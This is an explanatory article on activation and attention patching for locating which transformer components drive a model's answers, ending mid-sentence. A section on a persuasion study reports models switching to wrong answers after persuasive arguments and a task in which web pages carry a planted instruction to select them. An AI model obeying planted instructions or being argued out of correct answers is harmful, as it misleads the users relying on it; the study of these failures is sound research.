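# Activation and Attention Patching: Attributing a Model's Decisions to Its Components and Ranking Them

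## How attention heads work and what patching does

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network are responsible for a particular output. An experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal values (its activations) with values recorded while it processed another input, and measures how much the output changes. Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network used in today's large language models. Attention patching is the same operation on a transformer's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier piece of text contributes to how the network processes the current one.

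Patching is used to find which of a model's components made it choose one answer over another, and to rank them by importance. There are many candidates. Even GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 and is tiny by current standards, has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each, for a total of 1,200 heads in addition to its other components.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It first looks up a learned vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2), for each token in the text. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

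Each part adds its result to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it, so every position carries a running total of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it.

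After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual-stream vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model that has learned where the tower is gives "Paris" a much higher logit than "Rome".

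### One attention head, step by step

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ (most models rescale the vector first) by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$.

Queries and keys settle where the head reads. For the current position $i$ and some position $j$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. It then divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, added this division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent with variance 1, the dot product has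 variance $d_k$. Scores that large would push the softmax to an extreme where it hardly responds to small changes, and training would suffer. A softmax over the scaled scores gives the attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The sum runs only over positions up to $i$ because a language model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. For each position $i$, the weights are non-negative and add up to one.

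A modest difference in scores can produce a large difference in weights. Suppose that a head at the end of a five-token prompt has a scaled score of 3 for one earlier token and 0 for the other four positions, including its own. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^0$ is 1, the token with the higher score gets a weight of 20.1/24.1, or about 0.83, and each of the others gets about 0.04.

Next the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the sum through a last learned matrix $W_O$:

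$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The vector $h_i$ is the head's output at position $i$, and the layer adds it to the residual stream there.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its values and $W_O$ separately determine what it takes from them. An experimenter can therefore replace a head's attention weights alone (a pattern patch) or its whole output (an output patch). Heads in the same layer are also independent of one another. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the last step as multiplying the concatenated results of all heads by a single matrix, which Elhage and colleagues showed is equal to a sum with one term per head. This means an experimenter can swap one head's term without changing those of the other heads in the layer.

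### Three runs on a matched pair

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the basic experiment with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". The two have the same form and differ only in the landmark. The replacement should also have as many tokens as the original, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The experiment then takes three runs:

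1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store its activations. This is the donor run.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record the scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen component insert the activation stored in step 1. This is the recipient run. Record the two scores again.

If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome" from step 2 to step 3, the inserted activation contained information about the Eiffel Tower that the rest of the model uses.

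Suppose the third run patches one head in layer 20, at the last position only. Up to that head, everything is identical to the second run. There, the stored vector replaces the one the model has just computed. From layer 21 on, the model works as usual on a residual stream that now contains one term from another run, so the activations of later components may change too, and the final scores include the effects of those changes. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes the same mechanics for its own experiments, where the donor's stored value replaces the original rather than being added to it, and all other heads, positions and MLPs run unmodified.

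The effects of some patches are certain without running the model. A patch at the position of the first "The" does nothing, because the prompts are identical up to that point and later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so the two runs have the same activations there. A patch of the entire residual stream at the last position, after the last layer, always changes the answer to "Paris", because the logits depend only on that vector. Patches between these two extremes are more interesting because their effects can't be predicted this way.

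*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". Nanda patched the residual stream at every layer and position, one at a time. In the early layers, only patches at the third name, the giver of the bag, affected the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect shifted to the last token without appearing at any position in between. These results clearly show where the information was and when it moved but, as Nanda notes, not what the model computed with it along the way.

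The experimenter chooses how much of the model to patch. A patch can replace a residual-stream vector, as here, or something as small as a single neuron's activation at a single position. Attention heads are between these two in size.

### Why this is an experiment

Attention weights are easy to read off and plot, but they show only where a head reads. A head at the last position can put most of its weight on the Eiffel Tower tokens without supplying "Paris". The value it takes from those tokens may have nothing to do with cities, or later layers may not use what it adds.

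Probing has a similar weakness. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as a noun's grammatical number, from a model's activations. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, object that a successful probe establishes only a correlation, because the information may be present by coincidence, without the model using it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add the standard worry about confounders. Activations in some layer may predict that a model will refuse a request because an earlier layer encodes a different concept that affects both those activations and the refusal.

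Patching avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the activation. The second and third runs use the same weights and prompt and differ only in one inserted value, so any difference in the scores comes from that value. In medicine, a patient who took drug A cannot go back and take drug B instead. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig and colleagues observe that language models avoid it because researchers can run the same sentence through the model under any intervention.

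Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. They place interpretability methods on computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Patching belongs on the second rung. It supports claims of the form "editing this component changes this score, on average, over these prompts". They think claims about what a model would have done on a given prompt under an untested intervention remain largely unverifiable. The two positions can be reconciled, because running a patch on a prompt shows the effect of that patch on that prompt, but other patches have to be tested separately.

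### How patching differs from ablation

Ablation is a simpler intervention that replaces a component's activation with a constant, usually zero or the component's average over many texts. It needs no second prompt, but it removes everything the component was doing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a model reading "The Colosseum is in" has to represent, among other things, that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If zeroing a head ruins the answer, losing any of these could be the reason.

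In patching, the choice of donor prompt determines what varies. A donor run on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while one on an Italian version of the original sentence changes only the language. A pair of prompts that differ only in whether they say "the city of" or "the country of" isolates the components that determine which attribute of the Colosseum the model recalls. The same head may therefore matter a great deal in one of these experiments and not at all in another.

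A second, smaller advantage is that the model produced the stored activation on a normal sentence, whereas a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. Average values are a little better than zeros in this respect, since zero has no special meaning inside the network.

However, this control prevents patching from detecting computation that the two prompts share. The Eiffel Tower pair, for example, cannot show how the model determines that a place name should come next, because it does this equally well in both runs. A head that is essential to this step can show no effect under patching, even though ablating it would ruin the answer.

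### One technique under several names

The literature has at least four other names for activation patching, and they come with slightly different habits.

Vig and colleagues took the term *causal mediation analysis* from statistics. The classic illustration is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so part of the drug's total effect passes through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. In their study, the mediators were neurons and attention heads, and the outcome was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. To find out how much of this difference passes through one head, one keeps "nurse" in the prompt and gives the head the value it would have had with "man".

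Geiger and colleagues introduced the term *interchange intervention* in 2020, according to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). In this terminology, the donor's input is the "source" and the recipient's is the "base".

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced *causal tracing*, which doesn't need a second prompt. The researchers corrupted a run by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle", for example), then restored clean activations one place at a time. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring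 attention contributions recovered only 1.6. Using noise instead of a second prompt can change the results. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment by swapping in a different landmark instead of adding noise, the clear peak in the middle layers largely disappeared. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the name "causal tracing" because some researchers also use it for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one.

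*Resample ablation* usually means patching in the opposite direction, from a corrupted run into a clean one. Redwood Research built causal scrubbing on such replacements. The method swaps in activations from other inputs wherever a proposed explanation of the model implies that the swap should not matter, then checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. Geiger (2025) describes all of these methods in one formal language, causal abstraction.

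### From one component to all of them

Each patch tests one component, so researchers run a sweep to learn which components drove a decision. They repeat the third run for every head, or every head and MLP, and compare the results. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a sweep of the components behind a model's choice of which software tool to call. The experimenters ran requests for a tool A and a tool B. They replaced one component's output in the A run with its output from the B run, recorded the change in the score for A, and averaged over ten pairs of tools.

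In both models tested, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, fewer than 5% of the heads accounted for a disproportionate share of the total effect of attention. It is less clear whether attention or the MLPs mattered more. Attention made up 80–88% of the effect summed over all components. But heads greatly outnumber MLP layers, by 32 to 1 in Qwen, and the average MLP had about twice the effect of the average head in Gemma and about four times the effect in Qwen. Gemma's strongest heads had larger effects than its strongest MLPs, while in Qwen the strongest heads and MLPs had about the same effect.

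## What is replaced: attention weights, values or a head's whole output

Two prompts can differ in a head's attention weights, its values or both. Patching the head's output copies both at once, so it can show that the head matters but not whether the weights or the values are responsible. Vig and colleagues replaced attention weights alone in their 2020 gender-bias study, and researchers have since added several other ways to study a head's parts separately.

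### Five interventions

Let the superscript $D$ mark quantities from the donor run and $R$ those from the recipient run. Leaving out the matrix $W_O$, which is the same in both runs, three of the interventions produce these outputs at position $i$:

$$\text{pattern: } \sum_j A^{D}_{ij}\, v^{R}_j \qquad\quad \text{value: } \sum_j A^{R}_{ij}\, v^{D}_j \qquad\quad \text{output: } \sum_j A^{D}_{ij}\, v^{D}_j$$

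A query or key patch acts one step earlier, replacing the query $q_i$ or the keys $k_j$ so that the head computes new attention weights from a mix of donor and recipient vectors. With a donor query, the head attends to the positions in the recipient's text whose keys match that query. Donor keys leave the query unchanged but change which positions match it. If the query and all the keys come from the donor, the weights are the donor's too, and the result is the same as a pattern patch.

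Blocking attention between two positions needs no donor, because the experimenter just sets the score between them to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes that weight zero and scales up the remaining weights so that they still add up to one.

| Intervention | Taken from the donor | What an effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern patch | Attention weights | It matters where the head reads |
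| Value patch | Values, at all or some source positions | It matters what the head finds at those positions |
| Output patch | Weights and values together | The head passes on something that differs between the prompts |
| Query or key patch | Query or keys; the head recomputes its weights | The difference lies in what the head looks for (query) or in what matches (keys) |
| Blocking | Nothing | The model uses the direct route between two positions |

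Like ablation, and unlike the four patches, blocking can also reveal a route that the model uses in the same way on both prompts.

### A head with two source tokens

Suppose a head reads from two tokens and its values are single numbers. In the clean run, the weights are (0.9, 0.1) and the values are (2, −1). In the corrupted run, the weights are (0.2, 0.8) and the values are (1.5, −2). The head's output is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7 in the clean run and 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.3 in the corrupted run, a difference of 3.0.

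| Corrupted run with | Calculation | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × (−2) | −1.3 | – |
| Clean weights (pattern patch) | 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−2) | 1.15 | 2.45 |
| Clean values (value patch) | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Both (output patch) | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The separate gains add up to 3.35, more than the 3.0 that the output patch achieves. To see why, write $\Delta A_j$ and $\Delta v_j$ for the clean weight and value minus the corrupted ones:

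$$\text{full gain} = \sum_j \Delta A_j\, v^{R}_j + \sum_j A^{R}_j\, \Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_j\, \Delta v_j = 2.45 + 0.9 - 0.35$$

The last term is the interaction. Here the second token's value improves by 1 and the first token's by 0.5. A value patch alone gets most of its gain from the second token, because the corrupted weights are larger on that token. The clean weights give it little weight, so its improvement contributes much less once both patches are in place.

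This head's effect therefore can't be divided into 82% from the weights and 18% from the values, because a value patch alone recovers 30%. The shares also depend on the direction of the patch. Putting the corrupted weights into the clean run lowers the output from 1.7 to −0.4, a loss of 2.1, or 70% of the total. In a real model, later layers also respond non-linearly to whatever the head adds, which further complicates the attribution.

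The effects of value patches at different source tokens add up exactly within a head because the attention weights stay fixed. In the example, patching the first value gains 0.1 and patching the second gains 0.8.

Unlike patching, blocking brings no information from the clean prompt into the corrupted run. If the head in the corrupted run cannot read the second token, its weights become (1, 0) and its output rises to 1.5. This is a larger gain than either the pattern patch or the value patch achieves, but it comes only from removing a misleading source.

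### Telling the patches apart by the answer

A well-chosen pair of prompts can make each kind of patch produce a different answer. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, did this with looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Their small model follows links in a graph from one node to the next. In the donor run, the model is at node C and the graph links C to D, so the answer is D. In the recipient run, the model is at A and the graph links A to B, so the answer is B. The recipient's graph also has a link from C, but it goes to E.

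If a head's weights determine which link the model looks up, a pattern patch should make the head read the recipient's entry for C and change the answer to E, which is correct in neither run. An output patch should carry over D. Wu and colleagues found E in 77.8% of cases after pattern patches and D in 80.9% after output patches. They built a similar test for Ouro, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters, from sentences about people passing a letter along, and the figures were 71.1% and 93.8%.

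They also trained a small linear layer that, inserted between loops, enables Ouro to answer questions about eight successive transfers. It raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 251 out of 256. Copying only the attention patterns of sixteen heads from the run with the layer into the run without it gave 248 correct answers, while copying only the values gave none. In the graph model, copying the patterns raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, far short of the 99.7% achieved with the added layer, so much of the layer's effect must have depended on something other than these patterns.

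Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) went further in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* by separating queries from keys. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text, a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The donor and recipient images have the same shapes in a different order, with different letters, and the two questions ask about different shapes.

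Replacing the queries in eight heads with the donor's, at the word that names the shape, made the model answer as if it had received the donor's question in 81.0% of cases. When the image keys in eight heads were replaced with the donor's, the model gave the letter from the panel where the requested shape would have been in the donor's image in 83.1% of cases. With both replaced, the model picked the donor's panel but still read the letter from the recipient's image in 95.0% of cases. Replacing the image values with the donor's in the 16 heads that find the right panel left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases.

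These heads only find a location. Later heads read the letter, and patching their values changes the model's answer. When 32 of them took their values from the donor's image, the model gave the donor's letter for the recipient's panel in 93.7% of cases. A study that used only value patches would have missed the first group of heads.

A value patch can also show where information came from, because the experimenter can apply it to one source token at a time. Gandikota and colleagues identified 16 heads that carry the panel's location to the end of the prompt. Patching the values these heads read from all earlier tokens moved the answer in 87.5% of cases. Patching only the values from the shape word moved it in 47.3%, from the question mark after it in 9.9%, and from any other single token in at most 0.2%.

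Sometimes a patch works only if queries are patched too. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, studied number sequences whose steps eventually repeat, so that the model has to find the right earlier step and add it to the last number. To find which position in the donor run stored the step, they patched activations from that run into a recipient prompt that just repeated the number 100. When all the numbers are identical, the model does not attend to the position that stores the step, so it would not have used the copied step. They therefore copied the last token's queries from the donor too. The model then began to favour 100 plus the donor's step, provided that the other patch was at the position that stores the step and began no earlier than about layer 14.

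### Blocking attention between two tokens

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced blocking, which they called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". Only attention moves information between positions, so information about Beats Music has to reach the last token through some attention head. To find the layers where this happens, they blocked the last position from reading the subject's tokens in every head within a window of layers, then moved the window through the network. The window covered nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

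Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35–45%, with the peak in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject afterwards. Geva and colleagues stress that knockout differs from Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, which looks for activations that bring back the right answer when restored. Knockout shows where information travels but not what the information is, and blocking a window of nine layers doesn't identify which layer matters, let alone which head.

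A small effect is also hard to interpret, because the same information may arrive by another route. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the letter-reading heads from attending to the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases. Information about the letter had also reached the tokens between the shape word and the end of the prompt. When the researchers blocked both routes, only 2.6% of the answers remained correct.

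Removing any connection disturbs the model to some extent, so a large effect needs to be compared with a control. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how a model chooses among options that have names and descriptions, adds controls that block other kinds of connection in the same layers. Gandikota and colleagues instead block random heads from the same layers. When they blocked attention to the text in the 16 heads that carry the panel's location, the model kept its answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads.

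*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) combines blocking with patching. In a model that writes two-digit answers, the researchers first block the output positions from reading one input digit, which tests whether the model needs that route. They then leave the route open and replace the keys and values it carries with those from a donor prompt with a different digit. If the model then gives the donor prompt's answer, the route carries the information that determines the answer, which blocking alone could not have shown.

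Some researchers rescale an attention weight instead of removing it. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small usually repeats the false claim. When they multiplied two heads' attention weights on the false answer by five, the share of true answers rose from 5% to 46%. In Llama 3.1 8B, boosting the two most promising heads or switching off a third raised the share only from 15% to 22%.

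Multiplying a weight in this way leaves the others unchanged, so the weights no longer add up to one. Even a factor of zero therefore has a different effect from blocking. In the two-token example, setting the second weight to zero without rescaling the first gives an output of 0.3, whereas blocking gives 1.5.

### How persuasion changes a model's answer

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses most of these interventions to investigate what happens inside a model that answers a factual question correctly but switches to a wrong answer after reading an argument for it. Each question has four options. The persuasive prompt contains an argument for one of the wrong options, and the clean prompt has a neutral sentence in its place.

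They tested Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen-3 4B, starting from the questions that all four models answered correctly without persuasion. For each model, they kept the cases in which the argument moved it to the intended wrong option and the chosen answer led by at least 0.10 in probability both before and after the argument. This left 142 to 483 question–argument pairs per model. The results therefore describe successful and fairly clear-cut persuasion, not the many cases in which the models resisted.

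Sun and colleagues ran each persuasive prompt while replacing the output of each head and MLP in turn with its output from the clean run, and recorded how much the probability of the correct option rose. A very small number of heads, which they call decision heads, stood out. In Llama-3, patching head 24 in layer 17 (L17H24) restored 47.28 percentage points on average, while the next-best head restored 12.00. Gemma and OLMo also had one head far ahead of the rest. Qwen had two, with a less steep drop to the third head, which restored 21.86 points.

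They then repeated the patch with the attention weights alone:

| Model | Decision head | Output patch (points) | Pattern patch (points) | Pattern as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | L17H24 | 47.28 | 42.10 | 89% |
| Gemma-3 12B | L29H11 | 65.72 | 56.87 | 87% |
| OLMo-2 7B | L18H19 | 36.42 | 27.05 | 74% |
| Qwen-3 4B | L24H31 | 36.10 | 28.16 | 78% |
| Qwen-3 4B | L24H29 | 28.36 | 19.93 | 70% |

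Most of the effect comes from where these heads attend. The remaining 5.18 points for L17H24 include the interaction between its attention weights and values, so they don't measure the contribution of the values alone.

On a second task, the models had to choose the best of four web pages, one of which contained a planted instruction to select it. The pattern patch did nearly as well as the output patch in Llama (31.91 versus 32.19 points) and slightly better in OLMo (21.31 versus 21.17). In Gemma, a different head, L28H6, now had the largest effect.

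Sun and colleagues propose that the attention weights matter so much because decision heads copy. Each option's tokens already carry a code for its letter, and the head writes out the code of whichever option it attends to. In Llama-3, passing the average representation of an option through the head's value and output matrices gave a vector that pointed in almost the same direction as the head's real output for that option (a cosine similarity above 0.99). The codes for the four letters take up only three dimensions. Patching just those three dimensions of L17H24's output restored 50.41 points, while patching the rest of the output changed the probability by −0.36.

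If the head copies what it reads, a persuasive argument can change the answer by changing which option's key matches the head's query. Sun and colleagues found a single direction in the keys that largely controls this match. Shifting one option's key along it by eight standard deviations made the model choose that option in 56% of cases in Llama-3 and up to 90% in Qwen, where chance is 25%. A corresponding edit to the values left the rate at 25%. A small trained correction to the same heads' keys raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points on new prompts and left about 95% of the models' answers to clean prompts unchanged.

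### Replaying and freezing attention patterns

Something earlier in the network must change those keys. To find it, Sun and colleagues made a third version of each prompt that keeps the argument but removes the name of the wrong answer. For example, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" becomes "A person was a skilled navigator", and the model goes back to the correct option. They then patched between the named and anonymous versions, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time at the tokens of the answer options. Most of the layers with the largest effects were several layers before the decision heads.

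This doesn't yet show that the early layers work through the decision heads. They might affect the answer by some other path. Two further tests address this:

- *Replay:* apply the early patch, record the attention patterns that the decision heads then produce, and insert only these patterns into a fresh run without the early patch. If the answer moves as it did before, the change in the patterns is enough to produce the effect.
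- *Freezing:* apply the early patch but hold the decision heads' patterns at their original values. If the answer no longer moves, the effect depends on the change in the patterns.

Each test can succeed where the other fails. If the early layers had a second, equally good path to the answer, replaying the patterns could still reproduce the effect, but freezing them would not stop it. If the patterns were only one of several things that had to change, freezing them could stop the effect, but replaying them alone would achieve little. In all four models, replaying the decision heads' patterns reproduced much of the early patch's effect, and freezing them removed much of it. A few neighbouring heads in Llama, Gemma and OLMo generally accounted for a smaller part of the effect.

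Gandikota and colleagues ran a freezing test of the same kind. They patched the heads that find the right panel while holding the queries of the letter-reading heads at their original values, and the model kept its original answer in 98.4% of cases. When they froze random heads instead, the patch still changed the answer in 86.5% of cases.

Finally, Sun and colleagues looked for individual early heads. They considered heads that, when reading from the answer options, put at least 10% of their attention on the argument and that moved the correct option's probability by at least one point when patched alone. They selected eight in each model and patched the outputs of all eight at once. The recovered fraction is the share of the average difference between the two prompts that the patch reproduced:

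| Model | Named version into anonymous run | Recovered fraction | Anonymous version into named run | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 60.18 points | 72% | 37.82 points | 46% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 11.61 points | 12% | 60.37 points | 63% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 33.95 points | 66% | 28.23 points | 55% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 31.59 points | 32% | 25.53 points | 26% |

These early heads were selected partly for their individual effects, so sizeable joint effects are expected. The more informative results are that the joint effects are incomplete and that in Gemma they depend heavily on the direction of the patch. Measuring in probabilities may be part of the reason, because a model that starts out nearly certain can change a lot in logits before its probabilities change much. Where the patch moved Gemma's probability by only 12 points, the correct option's logit still fell by 4.5 relative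 to the wrong one. Overall, the evidence is stronger for the decision heads than for the early heads, which in Qwen leave about 70% of the difference unexplained.

### Adding averaged attention maps

All the pattern patches so far replace the attention weights for one prompt with those from another. Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, instead use "attention patching" to mean adding an averaged map to the attention weights of every head.

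Their map comes from the backward pass, the calculation that a training step uses to work out how each part of the network should change to make a desired answer more likely. For each head, this calculation produces a matrix of the same shape as its attention weights:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_k}} \Big( e_{ij} - \sum_m A_{im}\, e_{im} \Big)$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the rate at which the training loss changes as position $i$ puts more weight on position $j$. An entry of $R$ is large when the head already attends to $j$ and attending to it more would affect the loss differently from the head's current average. Each row of $R$ sums to zero, so adding a multiple of $R$ to the attention weights moves weight between positions and keeps each row's total at one, although individual weights can become negative.

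Katz and Wolf computed these maps for a set of training examples, averaged them for each head, and added the averages, multiplied by a step size, to the attention weights on new examples. They left the model's parameters alone. For comparison, they did the same with averages of the ordinary attention maps. These are some of their accuracies for GPT-2 XL:

| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Unchanged model | Ordinary maps added | Reversed maps added |
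|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Antonyms | 1 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Antonyms | 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Middle item of three | 10 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL never did the capitalisation task, but changing only its attention weights made it succeed almost every time. This shows what attention weights can make the model do, but it is poor evidence of how the model reaches an answer by itself or which heads it normally uses, because the method computes the reversed maps from the correct answers to the training examples and adds them to all heads at once. The ordinary maps contain no information about those answers, and their effects were inconsistent.

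### Why prompts must line up token by token

A row of attention weights has one entry for each position up to the current one. If the donor prompt has 40 tokens and the recipient has 43, the donor has no weights for three of the recipient's positions, and every weight after the prompts first become misaligned goes to the wrong token. Value and key patches have the same problem. An output patch is easier to align because it copies one vector per position, and the last token of one prompt usually corresponds reasonably well to the last token of the other.

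The simplest solution is to choose the words carefully. Gandikota and colleagues use only shapes whose names are single tokens, so that the two prompts differ at exactly one position. Chowdhury and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B partly because it represents every whole number from 0 to 999 as one token. Katz and Wolf require all their examples to have the same length and format because they could not average the maps otherwise.

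With natural text this is often impossible. In the persuasion study, an argument of several sentences replaces a short neutral remark, so the prompts cannot have the same length. The list of answer options is identical in both, though, and for the factual questions Sun and colleagues patch the attention weights over that list only. Even their anonymous prompts often differ in length from the originals (2,362 of 3,548), because "a person" may have fewer tokens than the name it replaces. The researchers matched the tokens of the answer options and patched there instead of padding the prompts with filler words.

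Even then, the matching words are at different distances from the start of the prompt. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so a query copied to a different position would have the wrong angle. Sun and colleagues tested how much their decision heads rely on this rotation by removing it. The option that received the most attention stayed the same in at least 94% of prompts. This suggests that a wrong angle matters little for these heads, but it would probably matter much more for heads that attend by position, such as to the previous token.

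### Patching weights and reading a heat map

Before anyone patched attention weights, researchers plotted them as heat maps and treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on what one means by an explanation. They proposed four tests, one of which compares learned weights with uniform ones, and found that the alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic even when they reproduced the model's predictions. In their view, the earlier paper had not shown that attention is useless as an explanation.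 *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, said the debate was unlikely to end soon and added the objection that changing weights without retraining the model can bias an evaluation. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns.

The two-token head shows how different weights can lead to the same prediction. If both values were 2, the output would be 2 whatever the weights were. Unlike a heat map, a pattern patch measures how the weights affect the model's output after passing through the head's values and the rest of the network. It does not fully settle the 2019 dispute, because it compares only two particular sets of weights, and a large effect does not show that the word with the highest weight in either set is the reason for the answer.

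Later experiments support the warning about heat maps. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer focused their attention equally sharply, but only one had a large effect when ablated. Katz and Wolf switched off all the heads of GPT-2 XL and then switched them back on in order of importance, scoring each ranking by how quickly accuracy recovered. On a task about capital cities with five examples in the prompt, ranking heads by the size of their attention maps scored 0.07, compared with 0.19 for a random order and 0.40 for a ranking by output patches.

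Heat maps are still useful for finding candidates. An earlier study had picked out heads in vision-language models by which parts of an image they attended to, and its top 100 included 23 of the 32 letter-reading heads that Gandikota and colleagues found by patching. But query patches redirected the answer in 74.0% of cases when applied to the 32 heads, compared with 64.2% for the 100. Value patches did so in 93.7% and 50.0% of cases, respectively. The comparison somewhat favours the 32 heads, because the researchers selected them on this task, while the 100 came from descriptions of comic-book panels.

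## What a patch measures

In the persuasion experiments, patching one head in Llama-3 raised the probability of the correct option by 47 points. A figure like this is a difference in score between two runs, so the same head can look decisive or irrelevant depending on which run receives the patch, how the two prompts differ and how the experimenter scores the answer.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

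The definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001. In the earlier example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, the total effect is the difference between taking the drug and not taking it, with patients using aspirin as they normally would in each case. The natural direct effect is the effect of taking the drug with only as much aspirin as patients would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the effect of going without the drug but taking as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. "Natural" means that the mediator has a value that one of the two treatments would have produced, as a patched activation does.

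For a language model, let $Y(p, z_q)$ be the score when the model reads prompt $p$ while one component has the activation it would have on prompt $q$. With a recipient prompt $r$ and a donor prompt $d$, the three effects are:

$$\text{total} = Y(d, z_d) - Y(r, z_r)$$
$$\text{natural direct} = Y(d, z_r) - Y(r, z_r)$$
$$\text{natural indirect} = Y(r, z_d) - Y(r, z_r)$$

An ordinary patch measures the natural indirect effect. The direct effect covers everything that doesn't pass through the chosen component, including effects that pass through other heads and MLPs.

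Vig and colleagues used these definitions in their study of gender bias, with the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she" as the score. For GPT-2, this ratio is 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and 13.1 after "The man said that". Because the ratio varies greatly between sentences, they divided each effect by the ratio for the unchanged sentence:

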